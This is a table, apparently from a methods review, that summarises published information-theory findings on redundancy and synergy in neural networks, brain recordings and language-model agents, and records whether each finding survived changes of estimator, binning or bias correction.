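| Finding | Estimator and measure | Changes tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers lose information about the input during training (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby) | 30 equal-width bins, mutual information | Bin size, activation function, other estimators | Order failed: the decline vanished with small bins and was absent with ReLU |
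| Dropout raises redundancy, and learning a harder task raises synergy (Proca and colleagues) | Three bins, MMI | 3, 4, 5 and 10 equal-population bins, I_min | Order survived, amounts varied |
| Information is easier to access in later layers (Ehrlich) | Exact probabilities in quantised networks, shared exclusions | Averages that need no redundancy measure | Order survived in very similar networks |
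| Redundancy in mouse visual cortex rises when an image changes (Venkatesh and colleagues) | Gaussian BROJA on ten principal components | 20 components, division by joint information, equal numbers of trials | Order survived |
| Pairs of neurons in auditory cortex have more synergy than redundancy (Lorenz and colleagues) | Uncorrected bins, BROJA | Three bias corrections | Sign reversed |
| V1, V2 and V3 have synergy about an angle (Lorenz and colleagues) | Uncorrected bins, MMI | Bias corrections, Gaussian estimator | Synergy no longer significant, corrected values agreed |
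| Large groups of brain areas share information about an angle (Lorenz and colleagues) | Gaussian MMI | Bias corrections | Redundancy survived, no discrete check possible |
| Psychedelics lower synergy (Liardi and colleagues) | Linear Gaussian model, MMI | NuMIT, I_ccs, I_dep | Order reversed by NuMIT, and the measures then agreed |
| Groups of language-model agents have synergy (Riedl and Rosas) | MMI, and a test using only mutual information | Second redundancy measure, bias corrections, null model for dependence on the past | Positive result survived |
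| Middle layers of language models are synergistic (Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues) | Norms, probably Gaussian MMI | Model families, experts, training checkpoints | Order survived these changes, but measure, estimator and summary remain untested |
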